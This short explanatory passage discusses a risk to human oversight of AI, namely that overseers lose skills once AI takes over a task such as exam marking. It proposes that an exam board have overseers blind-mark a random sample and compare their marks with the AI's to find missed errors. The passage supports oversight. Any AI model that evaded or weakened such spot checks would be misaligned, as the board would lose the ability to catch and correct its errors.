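Overseers may also lose the skills they need over time, because they get less practice at a task once AI does it. An exam board could reduce this risk by having its overseers mark a random sample of answers without seeing the AI's marks. Comparing their marks with the AI's would also help the board find errors that its usual checks had missed.
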